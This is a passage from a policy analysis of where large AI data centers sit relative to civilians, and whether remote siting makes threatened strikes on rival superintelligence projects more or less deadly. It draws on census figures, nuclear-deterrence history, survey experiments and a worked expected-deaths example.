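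SpaceXAI is also the clearest example of a company that has tried private power on a large scale, and its turbines have exposed neighbors to exhaust. The turbines at Colossus 1 ran for nearly a year without pollution controls or federal air permits, and environmental groups have challenged this in court. Gaffney's *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus* describes similar fights over the dozens of temporary turbines powering the company's expansion. Moving the turbines to the countryside would expose fewer people to their exhaust. Making a private plant as reliable as a grid would also require spare turbines that sit idle most of the time.

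A cheaper option is for grid operators to require campuses that stay connected to tolerate brief voltage dips. A PJM official said that the data centers in the July 2026 event were "too sensitive" and disconnected too early. Wind and solar plants once caused a similar problem, and PJM adopted voluntary guidelines for them in 2019. Six days before the event, federal regulators had ordered NERC to write its first enforceable standards for large computing sites by the end of 2026, but the rules on tolerating dips will probably not come until 2027. Owners would have to adjust or replace some protective equipment and accept a little more risk to their computers, but an attack on one line would be less likely to disconnect several gigawatts of data centers from the grid.

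Keeping military work off civilian clouds would remove one reason to attack them. The Pentagon has done this for some of its work, using military-only cloud regions and Google-supplied networks with no connection to the public internet. But according to The Intercept, Google says the Pentagon also uses Google's general public cloud, depending on how sensitive the data is. There is no public figure for the cost of full separation, but it would probably be high, since only commercial cloud companies can currently handle computing on the scale that modern armed forces want, according to UNIDIR.

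Separating military computing from civilian computing would help most in an ordinary war, when an enemy is looking for computers that support the other side's forces. It would do much less against the attack MAIM's proponents have in mind, because a government that fears a rival's superintelligence wants to stop the training run whether or not an army rents servers in the same building.

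## How close to people are the largest AI data centers now?

Most of the largest AI data centers in the United States are in a city or within 20 kilometers of one. Developers are moving toward thinly populated land, mainly to find electricity, and no company or government appears to have said that it chose a site to keep civilians away from a possible attack. Nearby populations range from about 1,000 people within 5 kilometers of the campus Meta is building at Holly Ridge, in rural Louisiana, to roughly 40,000 within 5 kilometers of the power plant that supplies Colossus 2 in Memphis.

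### The largest campuses

Epoch AI tracks 99 AI data centers with a combined 15.7 gigawatts of power for computing hardware. The five largest, all American, account for more than a quarter of that power. The table also includes two campuses that should eventually be bigger than any of those five are today. The town populations are mostly from the 2020 census. The last column gives rough estimates, made by adding up the populations of the places inside the circle or, for Louisiana, by applying the average density of the surrounding parish.

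| Campus | Power for computing (megawatts) | Nearest town or city (population) | People within 20 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | 1,246 now, 1,531 planned | Memphis, Tennessee (633,000) | Several hundred thousand |
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | 1,037 now, 1,925 planned | New Carlisle, Indiana (1,900) | About 100,000 |
| OpenAI Stargate Abilene | 824 now, complete | Abilene, Texas (125,000) | About 130,000 |
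| Meta Prometheus | 676 now | New Albany, Ohio (11,000) | Several hundred thousand |
| Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta | 636 now | Fayetteville, Georgia (19,000) | Several hundred thousand |
| Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin | Under 636 now, 2,263 planned | Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin (28,000) | More than 200,000 |
| Meta Hyperion | None yet, 2,064 planned | Holly Ridge, Louisiana (under 2,000) | About 17,000 |

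The power figures are estimates too. Epoch AI expects about 80 percent of them to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so the ranking of the top few data centers is uncertain.

Many people can live near a data center even when its host town is small. New Carlisle has about 1,900 people, and DataCenterNews' *AWS’s $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic’s AI growth* (2025) describes the campus there as 1,200 acres of former farmland. But most of South Bend, a city of about 100,000, is within 20 kilometers. Mount Pleasant is between Racine and Kenosha, which together have nearly 180,000 people. New Albany, where Meta is building Prometheus, is a suburb of Columbus.

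Colossus 2 has the most people nearby. It is in Whitehaven, a Memphis neighborhood, and its main power plant is just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. Earthjustice's *The Battle to Stop the AI Industry’s Illegal Pollution* reports homes within a mile of the turbines and six schools within two miles. Twenty-eight census tracts are within five miles (8 kilometers), according to The Next Web's *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted*. An average American tract has about 3,900 people, which suggests a population of around 110,000. If they were spread evenly, about 42,000 would live within 5 kilometers.

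In *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center*, Qiang, Huang and colleagues (2026) used satellite measurements to map where nitrogen dioxide had risen, and found that about 116,100 people live there, including 30,100 children. They estimate that the turbines' pollution causes about four premature deaths a year, only half of them within about 150 kilometers of the site. Moving the plant 50 kilometers into the countryside would therefore protect people much less from its exhaust than from the blast or debris of an attack.

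Hyperion is the most isolated of the seven. Richland Parish has about 14 people per square kilometer. At that density, a circle with a radius of 5 kilometers contains about 1,100 people, a small fraction of the Memphis figure. But Governing describes an elementary school less than a mile from the site that closed its front playground because of construction trucks. Meta has bought so much land, about 3,650 acres (15 square kilometers), that a point 5 kilometers from the middle of the campus may be only 3 kilometers from the fence.

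Abilene is in between. It is surrounded by ranchland, but the campus is at the edge of the city, and the Texas Observer reports densely populated neighborhoods less than two miles from its gas plant. One family's house is roughly 500 yards (460 meters) from the plant, according to Floodlight's *This permit, common for dry cleaners*. A rival that followed Hendrycks's suggestion to disable the power plant instead of the computers could therefore still endanger neighbors if it used a weapon rather than a cyberattack.

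Moving a data center a fairly short distance can greatly reduce the number of people nearby. OpenAI's next Texas site is in Shackelford County, only 20 kilometers from the first. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* (2026) projects the new site at 1,400 megawatts. The county had about 3,100 people in 2020, or little more than one per square kilometer. If the population density around the site is typical of the county, about 100 people live within 5 kilometers.

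### What the 67 percent figure counts

In *Most new data centers in the U.S. are coming to rural areas*, Seets and Radde (2026) analyzed an industry database for the Pew Research Center as it stood in February 2026. They found that 67 percent of more than 1,500 planned data centers were in rural areas, compared with 13 percent of those already operating. News reports often say that two thirds of new American data centers will be rural. Investigate Midwest's *Data centers have moved into rural America so have the concerns* (2026), for example, credits the 67 percent figure to Pew.

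The "planned" category includes sites under construction and "land banked" sites, where a company holds land for possible later use. Many of these may never become data centers. The count also includes data centers of every kind and treats a small one the same as a gigawatt AI campus.

The definition of "rural" matters even more. Seets and Radde used the Census Bureau's, under which a densely built-up area is urban if it has at least 5,000 people or 2,000 housing units. Everything else is rural, including a field across the road from a suburb. The Daily Yonder, a news outlet that covers rural America, treats a site as rural only if its county is outside every metropolitan area. By that standard, it found that about 6 percent of operating data centers and 12 percent of those approved or under construction in June 2026 were rural. New Carlisle's farmland is rural under the Census Bureau's definition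 but not under The Daily Yonder's, because it belongs to the South Bend metropolitan area.

NYU Tandon School of Engineering's *Inside the Urban Machine* reports that 97.5 percent of 4,283 data centers are in metropolitan or micropolitan areas. A micropolitan area can be centered on a town of only 10,000 people, so this figure doesn't mean that nearly all data centers are in big cities.

Population density is a better measure for judging the advice on remote siting. *The Environmental Costs and Geography of U.S. Data Center Expansion* (Hernandez-Cortes, Meng and Weber, 2026) matched data centers to census tracts. For data centers that opened between 2010 and 2023, the tracts averaged 1,534 people per square kilometer. The average fell to 610 for those opening in 2024 and 2025, and to 383 for those planned for 2026 to 2030. New data centers are therefore going to less populated places, although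 some of the planned ones will never be built. Even 383 is about twice the maximum that U.S. guidance recommends around a new nuclear reactor, but a few crowded tracts probably raise the average.

Most Americans don't live near a data center that a rival might attack over superintelligence. Seets and Radde found that 38 percent live within five miles of an operating data center, but most of those data centers are ordinary facilities that a rival would have no such reason to attack.

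### What decides a location

Available power, rather than the delay in reaching users, is now the main factor in choosing a site, according to Data Center Frontier's *The Rural Data Center Boom Comes Into Focus*. Developers can build a data center in one or two years, but new transmission lines take longer, according to *Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers* (2026). Developers therefore look for places that already have a strong grid connection or where they can burn gas on site. The Texas Tribune attributes part of the rush to build in Texas to the state's gas reserves.

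Remote places may not have spare power. Meta and the utility Entergy plan ten gas plants to supply Hyperion, totaling 7.5 gigawatts, which Fortune (2026) calculates would increase Louisiana's grid capacity by more than 30 percent.

The most obvious reason to build in the countryside is land, since few cities have a vacant thousand-acre plot for sale. A site also needs fiber-optic cables, preferably along more than one route. Water matters most where an operator cools the chips by evaporating it. Colossus 2 mainly uses air-cooled equipment, which needs much less water.

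States use tax breaks to compete for data centers. Louisiana Economic Development's *Meta selects Northeast Louisiana* says Meta expected to use a new state incentive program and would spend more than $200 million on local infrastructure such as roads and water systems. Quick permits can influence the choice of location as much as low taxes. Epoch AI suggests that Colossus 2's turbines are in Mississippi because approval may have been faster there. Mississippi treated the turbines as mobile equipment, so they didn't need the usual permits for a power plant.

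Local opposition can send a project toward people or away from them. Lordstown, Ohio, has banned future data centers, and residents have opposed a site in Michigan, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate*. Rural residents were the most concerned about data centers in a survey of about 1,000 adults reported by Investigate Midwest. Their main concerns were electricity costs, the loss of farmland and water use. Opposition may also push projects toward communities with less political influence, as Canary Media's *After a white town rejected a data center* describes in South Carolina.

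### Whether inference pulls computing back toward cities

AI models can be trained in a data center a continent away from their developers, because nobody is waiting for an immediate answer. Users do wait for answers during inference, and in a spoken conversation, for example, people notice a pause of a few tenths of a second.

Moving a campus a hundred kilometers farther from its users would add only about one millisecond to each round trip of data. If an AI agent contacted the campus 50 times during a task, the move would add a twentieth of a second in total, while the model would probably spend minutes on the work itself.

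The strongest reasons to run inference near cities are existing buildings and cables, direct links to a customer's other computers, and laws that require data to stay in a particular country. These favor many smaller sites in established data center areas, but they don't seem to be drawing the largest campuses back toward cities. Abilene and Colossus 2 do both training and inference, and planned data centers are becoming more rural even as more people use AI. If inference keeps growing, companies may add computing in cities while keeping their biggest sites, the ones a rival most fears, in the countryside.

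### China's western computing program

China has a national policy of moving computing inland, "East Data, West Computing", which the government launched in 2022 with eight computing hubs. Its stated aims are economic: to use the west's renewable energy and cheaper land, to relieve the crowded east's power supply, and to bring investment to poorer provinces. Under the plan, storage, backup and other work that can tolerate delays goes west, while services that need fast responses stay near users in the east.

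Some large AI sites have followed. *AI data centers updates* (Epoch AI, 2026) names ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, as the possible owner of the chips at a data center in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia. Huawei has a data center at Horinger, in the same region, which Epoch AI covered in a November 2026 report. There seems to be no reliable public count of how much of China's AI computing is now in the west. A total for the eight hubs wouldn't show this, because three of them are around Beijing, Shanghai and the cities of Guangdong.

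The program could move a data center 1,500 kilometers west without reducing the number of people near it. One of the western hubs is around Chengdu and Chongqing, two municipalities with a combined population of more than 50 million. Horinger is just south of Hohhot, a city of over three million.

China has moved industry inland for military reasons before. In the Third Front campaign, which began in 1964, Mao Zedong's government built factories in remote mountain areas so they could survive an American or Soviet attack. The MAIM advice is meant to protect civilians rather than the data centers.

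### Federal land and military bases

The US government is also offering its own land. In July 2025 President Trump ordered the Interior, Energy and Defense departments to make sites available for data centers. The Energy Department chose Savannah River in South Carolina, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and the Idaho National Laboratory, mainly because they already had power equipment and might get permits faster.

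All four sites have been used for nuclear work, and some have a lot of empty land around them as a result. The Idaho laboratory covers about 2,300 square kilometers of desert, but Oak Ridge adjoins a town of about 31,000 people. Savannah River made material for nuclear weapons, and Canary Media reports that workers recently found a radioactive wasp nest there. Distance from homes would protect people less at such a site if an attack could spread radioactive waste, so a planner would need to know what is stored near the computers.

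Military bases vary just as much in how close they are to people. In October 2025 the Air Force invited companies to propose data centers on five of them. Edwards, in the Mojave Desert, has few neighbors, but Davis-Monthan is inside Tucson. A base is already a likely target in a war, so a data center there could be hit in an attack on something else on the base.

The federal plans and the announcements for the big commercial campuses discuss power, speed, investment and jobs, but none appear to mention civilian protection as a reason for choosing a site. Companies may prefer not to tell a town that its new data center could be a target. Without a public statement, though, the move to rural areas doesn't show that anyone has adopted the MAIM advice.

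### The people on the site

In thinly populated areas, construction workers can outnumber nearby residents. Digital Watch's *Louisiana AI hub takes shape as Meta marks progress* reports about 3,700 construction workers at Hyperion a year into the project and an expected peak of 5,000 by mid-2026. The peak would be more than four times the estimated 1,100 people living within 5 kilometers. After Meta enlarged its plans, Louisiana Economic Development's *Meta Commits More Than $50 Billion for North Louisiana Project* said the campus would support 7,500 construction jobs and 1,000 permanent ones.

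The number of people on site falls sharply when construction ends. The Consumer Federation of America (2025) expected only about 100 permanent jobs at Abilene. Very few people might therefore be in danger at a finished campus in an empty area, especially at night.

Companies start using a campus long before they finish it. At Abilene, the first building was running by late September 2025, and Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026) estimates that the last two came into use in November 2026, so workers were building next to running chips for about 13 months. Meta expects construction at Hyperion to continue through 2030, but Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion* (2026) projects more than a gigawatt of computing there by the end of 2028. A rival afraid of superintelligence might want to strike during this period, before the campus reaches full power and while thousands of civilians are still working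 there.

### What another hundred kilometers would cost

Suppose a company moves a planned one-gigawatt campus 100 kilometers (62 miles) farther from a city and has to extend the grid to reach it. In American grid operators' planning estimates, suitable high-voltage lines cost very roughly $3 million to $6 million a mile. Building two separate lines, so that the campus can keep running if one fails, would cost about $370 million to $740 million. Burying fiber-optic cable costs on the order of $100,000 a mile, so three routes would add less than $20 million.

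A one-gigawatt campus would cost about $38 billion, based on Abilene's estimated cost of $31.2 billion for 824 megawatts, so the extra lines and cables would add 1 to 2 percent. The full added cost would be somewhat higher, since the company might also have to pay for roads, water pipes and housing for workers.

Delay could cost much more. If a gigawatt's $30 billion of computing hardware stays useful for five years, each month it sits idle wastes about $500 million. The loss could be larger if customers are waiting. Anthropic's rent for Colossus 1, a 340-megawatt site, works out to about $3.7 billion a month per gigawatt. At these rates, if waiting for a power line delayed the campus by a year, the cost could be $6 billion to $44 billion. A company could reduce the waste by ordering its chips later, but it would still lose a year to its competitors.

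The added cost of building far from cities depends mostly on whether the site already has power. A developer that finds empty land beside a strong transmission line might pay almost nothing extra, and might even save money on the land. One that has to wait for a new line could lose more in a month than the line costs to build. Because new gas turbines are backordered, only companies that already have turbines or can rent them can avoid the wait by generating power on site. A siting rule that set only a minimum distance from cities could be very expensive in some regions, while one that steered developers toward thinly populated land along existing lines would cost much less.

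## Does remote siting make a threat of force more usable?

Remote siting could make an attack on a data center somewhat more likely, because a government that expects to kill few civilians has one less reason to hold back. If attacks became likely enough, moving data centers away from people could lead to more deaths than it prevented. In surveys, people support a strike less when they expect it to kill more civilians, but the effect is often modest. A government threatening a nuclear-armed rival would probably worry more about starting a war than about killing civilians in the strike. Whether remote siting saves lives overall therefore depends mostly on how it changes the chance of that war.

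### The objection

The usability of a threat is how willing a state would be to carry it out, given the consequences. A missile strike on a data center in a crowded suburb could bring retaliation, condemnation abroad and protests at home, and the leaders who ordered it might dread killing civilians. A strike on a data center on an empty plain could still bring retaliation, but it would bring less condemnation and protest, and leaders would have less fear of killing civilians. It would also pass the law of war's proportionality test more easily.

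Few writers, if any, seem to have argued that siting AI data centers remotely makes a threat of force against them more usable. The objection is mainly an inference from older debates about nuclear weapons. The closest discussion is in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* by Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. Delaney advises people who prefer MAIM to an American race for superintelligence to build data centers in remote places, so that rivals can sabotage them "with less loss of life". For people who prefer the race, Delaney recommends nearly the opposite, which is to harden data centers and commit to severe retaliation. Delaney thus treats easier sabotage as a benefit of remote siting, at least for those who want sabotage to remain possible.

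*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests, among its research questions, that a state might be able to demonstrate that its retaliatory strikes would hit only data centers and not population centers. This would be easier to demonstrate if the data centers were far from cities. The demonstration would reassure people in the cities, but it would also show the rival government that the state had prepared a strike it would be willing to order.

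### Nuclear weapons designed to kill fewer people

Governments have had this argument several times about weapons meant to do less damage. In June 1977 the Washington Post reported that the United States planned to build the neutron bomb, a small hydrogen bomb that releases more of its energy as radiation and less as blast. A one-kiloton neutron bomb would give a tank crew roughly the same dose of radiation as an ordinary ten-kiloton fission weapon. NATO expected to fight Soviet tanks in West Germany, where towns lie close together, and wanted a warhead that could stop the tanks while leaving more of the towns standing.

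Supporters of the neutron bomb argued that the Soviet Union doubted NATO would ever use its larger warheads, because they would destroy the country NATO was defending, and that Soviet leaders would take a less destructive weapon more seriously. Critics replied that a president would be quicker to use a less destructive weapon, and that nobody knew how to stop a nuclear war once it had started, even with small weapons. President Carter postponed production in 1978. President Reagan ordered it in 1981, but the United States kept the warheads on its own territory and scrapped them after the Cold War.

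The argument came up again over low-yield warheads. In 1993 Congress banned research that could lead to a new nuclear weapon of less than 5 kilotons, partly out of concern that such weapons would blur the line between conventional and nuclear war. It repealed the ban in 2003. In the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon proposed putting a low-yield warhead on some submarine missiles, and the Navy had deployed it by early 2020. Outside experts estimate its yield at about 5 kilotons, compared with about 90 for the standard version.

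The Pentagon worried that Russia might use a small nuclear weapon in a war it was losing, expecting that an American president would not answer with a large one. It argued that a small American weapon would remove that temptation and so "raise the nuclear threshold". Critics pointed out that Russian radar operators can't tell the yield of an incoming warhead, so they might respond as if it were a large one. Secretary of Defense James Mattis supported the new warhead but told Congress that any nuclear weapon used at any time would be "a strategic game-changer". General James Cartwright, a former vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, acknowledged in 2016 that making a weapon smaller also made it "more thinkable".

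Accurate weapons can also make a threat of force more usable. In *The Nukes We Need* (2009), Keir Lieber and Daryl Press calculated how many people would die if the United States attacked China's 20 silos for long-range missiles. High-yield warheads exploding on the ground would kill 3 to 4 million people, mostly through fallout, while accurate low-yield bombs exploding in the air would kill fewer than 1,000. They argued that an enemy losing a conventional war might not believe an American threat to kill millions, but would believe a threat to destroy its missiles while killing far fewer people. China could do the same calculation, and if it feared that the United States was willing to carry out such a strike, it might prepare to launch its own missiles sooner.

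Both sides in these debates expected a leader to be more willing to use a weapon that killed fewer people. Supporters thought the enemy would notice this and behave more cautiously, so the weapon would go unused, while critics thought a leader would use it in some crisis. Nobody has used a neutron bomb or the new submarine warhead, which is consistent with both views.

In the nuclear cases, the state making the threat paid for a less destructive weapon. With remote siting, the target's owner reduces the death toll instead, and the attacker can use the weapons it already has. A country that moves its data centers to the desert therefore makes its rival's threats against it more usable, even if the rival does nothing in return.

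### What surveys have found

Survey experiments can test the first step of the objection, that people are more willing to attack when they expect fewer civilian deaths. Researchers randomly assign people to read slightly different versions of an invented crisis, then compare their answers.

*Civilian Casualties and Public Support for Military Action* (2019) provides the most direct evidence. Robert Johns and Graeme Davies ran four experiments with representative samples of people in the United States and Britain, varying the number of foreign civilians killed in stories about Western military action. In every experiment, support was lower when more civilians died. The effect was moderate and changed little when the researchers described the victims in more human terms or changed their religion, so people seemed to respond mainly to the number of deaths.

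In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017), Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino tested much larger civilian death tolls. They told Americans that Iran had attacked a US aircraft carrier and that the resulting American invasion had stalled. Respondents could continue the invasion, which would kill about 20,000 more American soldiers, or drop a nuclear weapon on Mashhad, Iran's second-largest city, to shock Iran into surrendering. The share who preferred the bomb fell only from about 56 percent when it would kill 100,000 civilians to about 48 percent when it would kill 2 million. At either death toll, around 60 percent said they would approve of the bombing if the president ordered it.

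*Atomic Aversion*, an earlier experiment by Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013), kept civilian deaths the same and varied the chance of success. Respondents read that al-Qaeda was working on a nuclear weapon in a remote Syrian town. The United States could attack with conventional or nuclear missiles, and either would kill about 1,000 civilians. When both had a 90 percent chance of success, about 19 percent of respondents preferred the nuclear attack. When the conventional missiles' chance fell to 45 percent, just over half did. Many people who were reluctant to use nuclear weapons accepted them when they thought they would work much better.

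*Public Opinion and the Democratic Peace* (Michael Tomz and Jessica Weeks, 2013) used a scenario closer to MAIM, in which a country was developing nuclear weapons and the respondents' government could attack its nuclear sites. Support for an attack was about 13 percentage points lower in Britain, and 11 points lower in the United States, when that country was a democracy. Most of the difference arose because respondents saw a democracy as less threatening and an attack on it as more immoral. Expectations about the attack's cost or chance of success explained little.

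Together, these studies support a limited version of the objection. If remote siting cut the expected deaths from a strike from 1,000 to 20, public support for it would probably rise, but perhaps not by much, and a rival's apparent intentions could matter more. These studies' numbers may not apply directly to data centers, though. In the Iran experiment, killing civilians saved American soldiers in a war that had already begun, whereas a strike under MAIM might come in peacetime. People may also respond differently to a drop from 1,000 deaths to 20 than to one from 2 million to 100,000.

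These respondents were ordinary people in democracies, and they faced no consequences for their answers. A Chinese or Russian leader may care less about voters, and any leader would have to consider how the victim might respond. Reid Pauly (2018), in *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?*, studied the records of 26 war games that American officials and experts played between 1958 and 1972. The players were reluctant to use nuclear weapons, even against opponents that had none. If leaders are generally more cautious than the public, both civilian deaths and the danger of retaliation might restrain them more than the surveys suggest.

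### What else holds governments back

Most critics of MAIM doubt that its threats are credible, but they rarely cite civilian deaths as a reason. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. A missile strike on an American data center would be even more provocative. They think China's leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. They also doubt that an attacker could be confident of success, since the owner might rebuild or move the training elsewhere.

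In the RAND commentary *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) question whether even a credible threat would work. They argue that a government that gives in loses its AI project, which is about the same loss it would suffer from sabotage, so it may as well continue. They also worry that each side would watch the other for a moment of danger that is very hard to recognize, producing a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr adds that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

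Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these critics judge MAIM by the standards of nuclear retaliation. A state that acts before its rival succeeds doesn't need forces that can survive a first strike, and the rival doesn't need to know who carried out the sabotage. They expect attitudes to change as governments understand what superintelligence could do, and note that Mutual Assured Destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. They also argue that the threat could be useful even against a state that refuses to stop, because that state would have to spend money on protection and might choose less dangerous research methods. They say the danger of escalation comes from racing to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM.

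These replies address the problem of attribution better than the fear of nuclear war. Even if the attacker does not need to retaliate for anything, the victim can still retaliate against it. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that when an issue is important enough to a nuclear-armed state, it can answer any coercive threat by raising the risk of nuclear war. He is writing about threats from a state that already has very advanced AI, but the argument applies equally to a state that threatens to bomb its rival's AI project.

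In another chapter of the same collection, Karl Mueller argues that a state's beliefs about AI matter more than what the AI can do. Chinese leaders who expected to copy American advances and put them to better use might have no interest in attacking. Mueller also thinks it is hard to make a credible threat to punish an attack that is limited or deniable. A missile strike would be hard to deny, so the attacker would have more reason to fear retaliation for it than for covert sabotage. Missile strikes are also the only kind of attack in which distance from homes protects many people.

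Delaney roughly estimates a 70 percent chance that China would expect American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If China did expect this, Delaney thinks there is a 60 percent chance that its sabotage would delay American AI by at least six months, and a further 60 percent chance that the United States would then back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25 percent chance that MAIM correctly describes what will happen. These are one person's judgments, but they show that the threat depends on several other conditions, wherever the data centers are.

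An attack would also have to achieve enough to be worth the risk. A computer model published in 2026 suggests that a government would need to hit several dozen sites to delay a rival's progress toward superintelligence by a few years. The delay would be shorter if the victim gave its surviving chips to its leading developer. These results depend heavily on uncertain forecasts about AI research, but they suggest that a government would gain little from hitting a single site, whether or not anyone lived nearby. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose strengthening this reason for restraint by making the AI industry better able to survive an attack.

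The need to hit many sites also limits how much remote siting can change an attacker's calculations. Suppose an attack must destroy 40 sites, and a strike kills 1,000 people at an urban site and 20 at a remote one. If all 40 sites are urban, the attack kills 40,000 people. If owners move 35 of them to remote areas, it kills 5,700, including 5,000 near the five sites still in cities. An attacker unwilling to kill thousands of people would still have that reason to hold back unless nearly all the sites had moved.

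### What happened when governments considered preventive strikes

Past decisions about attacking nuclear programs also suggest that civilian deaths are rarely the main restraint. In 1964 American officials considered attacking China's nuclear facilities before its first bomb test, which took place that October. The test site was in the Xinjiang desert, far from any large city, although some of the plants were in cities. A State Department study concluded that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power enough to justify the political damage and military risks of an attack. In September President Johnson and his advisers decided they would rather let the test happen than attack without provocation.

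Concern for civilians influenced the timing of Israel's 1981 attack on the Osirak reactor but did not prevent it. The Israeli government said that it had to act before the reactor began operating, because bombing it later could spread radioactive fallout over Baghdad, and that it chose a Sunday because it expected the foreign workers to be away. This concern may even have hurried the decision, since Israel believed that waiting would make the attack unacceptable. A state planning a conventional strike on a data center would not face this pressure to act early unless the site had a reactor or a town was growing up around it.

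Nearby civilians have given some targets little protection. In June 2025 Israel killed Iranian nuclear scientists in their homes in Tehran, along with relatives and neighbors. Iran struck Gulf data centers the following year, when it was already under attack. These attackers thought either that they could withstand retaliation or that they had little left to lose.

*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) examined cases from 1941 to 2000 and found that states were more likely to attack or consider attacking a nuclear program when they had fought its owner before, when the two had very different foreign policies, and when the owner was highly autocratic. All three conditions make the program seem more threatening. By analogy, a government's decision to strike a data center would probably depend more on how much it fears the owner than on how many houses are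 nearby.

This weakens the usability objection but does not refute it. Even if the danger of war is the main restraint, a smaller restraint could still matter to a government that was almost ready to attack.

### Making the threat believable

Supporters of remote siting can accept that it makes a threat more usable and argue that this is an advantage, because a threat deters a rival only if the rival believes it. In MIRI's analysis of MAIM, a credible threat requires both the capability to act and the will to do so despite the consequences a state would bring on itself. Expected civilian deaths are one of those consequences. If moving the data centers reduces the expected deaths, a rival may believe the threat and abandon a dangerous project without a strike.

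Without remote siting, a government could protect its race to superintelligence by putting its training campuses in its biggest cities. The people living nearby would discourage a rival from attacking, whereas Schelling's hostages restrained their own government. This would leave the government freer to do something that might endanger everyone. Anyone who thinks the race is a serious danger has reason to object to urban siting, even if it makes a missile strike less likely.

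This defense assumes governments know what they must do to avoid an attack. If the United States threatens to strike when China runs fully automated AI research, China can stay safe only if it knows what counts as such research and the United States can tell whether it is happening. The guest commentary in AI Frontiers argues that observing a rival's progress is harder than the MAIM proposal suggests. If American intelligence were wrong, China could keep to its side of the bargain and still be attacked, and remote siting would make that mistake more likely by making the strike easier to order.

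Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence doesn't need a precise line. American generals have indicated that they might respond with nuclear weapons to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack, without saying how destructive, and no rival has tested them by taking down the US power grid. But a government that shuts down another country's grid knows the act is hostile, while a company that gives its AI systems a little more research to do each month may not realize it has crossed a line, and its government may not know either. Early warnings and minor sabotage could help make the line clearer, as Hendrycks and Khoja suggest, provided each side understood them.

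More usable missile threats would be most dangerous if states had no other means of deterrence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) point out in *Against racing to AGI* that better cybersecurity and physical security could make covert sabotage ineffective. Deterrence would then depend entirely on missiles, which they call "a dangerously unstable situation". For example, a government might fire at a data center because it wrongly believed its rival was training its most advanced system there. They add that a race without deterrence would also raise the risk of nuclear escalation, and they don't claim to know which situation would be worse.

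Delaney advises supporters of MAIM not to pursue the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals can rely on cyberattacks and need missiles less. If that worked, the usability of missile strikes would matter much less. But weak security would make it easier for criminals and spies to steal powerful AI models.

### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented to show the arithmetic and are not estimates of real risks.

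Suppose a company can build a data center in a city or in a remote place. Over its lifetime, the city site has a 1 percent chance of being struck, and a strike would kill 1,000 people. A strike on the remote site would kill only 20 people, but the chance of one is 5 percent because a less deadly strike is easier to order. Multiplying the chance of a strike by the number of deaths gives 10 expected deaths for the city site and 1 for the remote site. Remote siting is better in this case, even though it makes a strike five times as likely. The chance of a strike on the remote site would have to reach 50 percent for the expected deaths to be equal.

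Now suppose that any strike has a 5 percent chance of starting a war that kills a million people. Each strike then adds 50,000 expected war deaths, far more than the deaths at either site. Total expected deaths are 510 for the city (1 percent of 51,000) and 2,501 for the remote site (5 percent of 50,020), so remote siting is now much worse.

If strikes on remote sites are less likely to start a war, the remote site's total expected deaths can fall slightly below the city's. With a 1 percent chance of war, a strike on the remote site adds 10,000 expected war deaths, and the site's total falls to 501.

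| | City site | Remote site, same chance of war | Remote site, lower chance of war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a strike | 1% | 5% | 5% |
| Deaths at the site in a strike | 1,000 | 20 | 20 |
| Expected deaths at the site | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that a strike starts a war | 5% | 5% | 1% |
| Chance of a strike that starts a war | 0.05% | 0.25% | 0.05% |
| Total expected deaths | 510 | 2,501 | 501 |

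The outcome depends mainly on the chance of a strike that starts a war, which is the chance of a strike multiplied by the chance that it leads to war. In this example, remote siting makes a strike five times as likely, so to break even it has to cut the chance that a strike leads to war to about a fifth of what it was. If that chance stayed at 5 percent, remote siting could raise the chance of a strike only from 1 percent to about 1.02 percent before it caused more deaths than it prevented.

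Even a small risk of war can outweigh the lives saved by choosing a remote site. If a strike on either site had the same chance of starting a war that killed a million people, the remote site would be the worse choice once that chance exceeded about 1 in 4,400. Someone who thinks a missile strike between nuclear powers is riskier than that has more reason to focus on preventing the strike than on how many people live near the target.

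The example assumes the fivefold increase in strikes, which supporters of deterrence would dispute. The chance of a strike is the chance that a government starts a project its rival can't accept, multiplied by the chance that the rival then attacks. For the city site, the government might have a 50 percent chance of going ahead because it doubts the threat, and the rival a 2 percent chance of attacking, which gives 1 percent overall. For the remote site, the rival might have a 50 percent chance of attacking. If the government knew this and had only a 2 percent chance of going ahead, the overall chance would still be 1 percent. If it still had a 10 percent chance of going ahead, the overall chance would be 5 percent, as in the table.

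The table also leaves out deaths that the AI project itself might cause. Suppose each project that went ahead had a one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people on Earth, which is 8,000 expected deaths per project. This would add 4,000 expected deaths for the city site, where a project has a 50 percent chance of going ahead, and 800 for the remote site, where the chance is 10 percent. The remote site would then have fewer expected deaths in total, about 3,300 compared with about 4,500, even if remote siting did nothing to reduce the chance of war after a strike. People who believe that superintelligence could cause human extinction may therefore reasonably support a more usable threat, if they also believe that the threat would stop the project.

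### Whether an empty target makes war less likely

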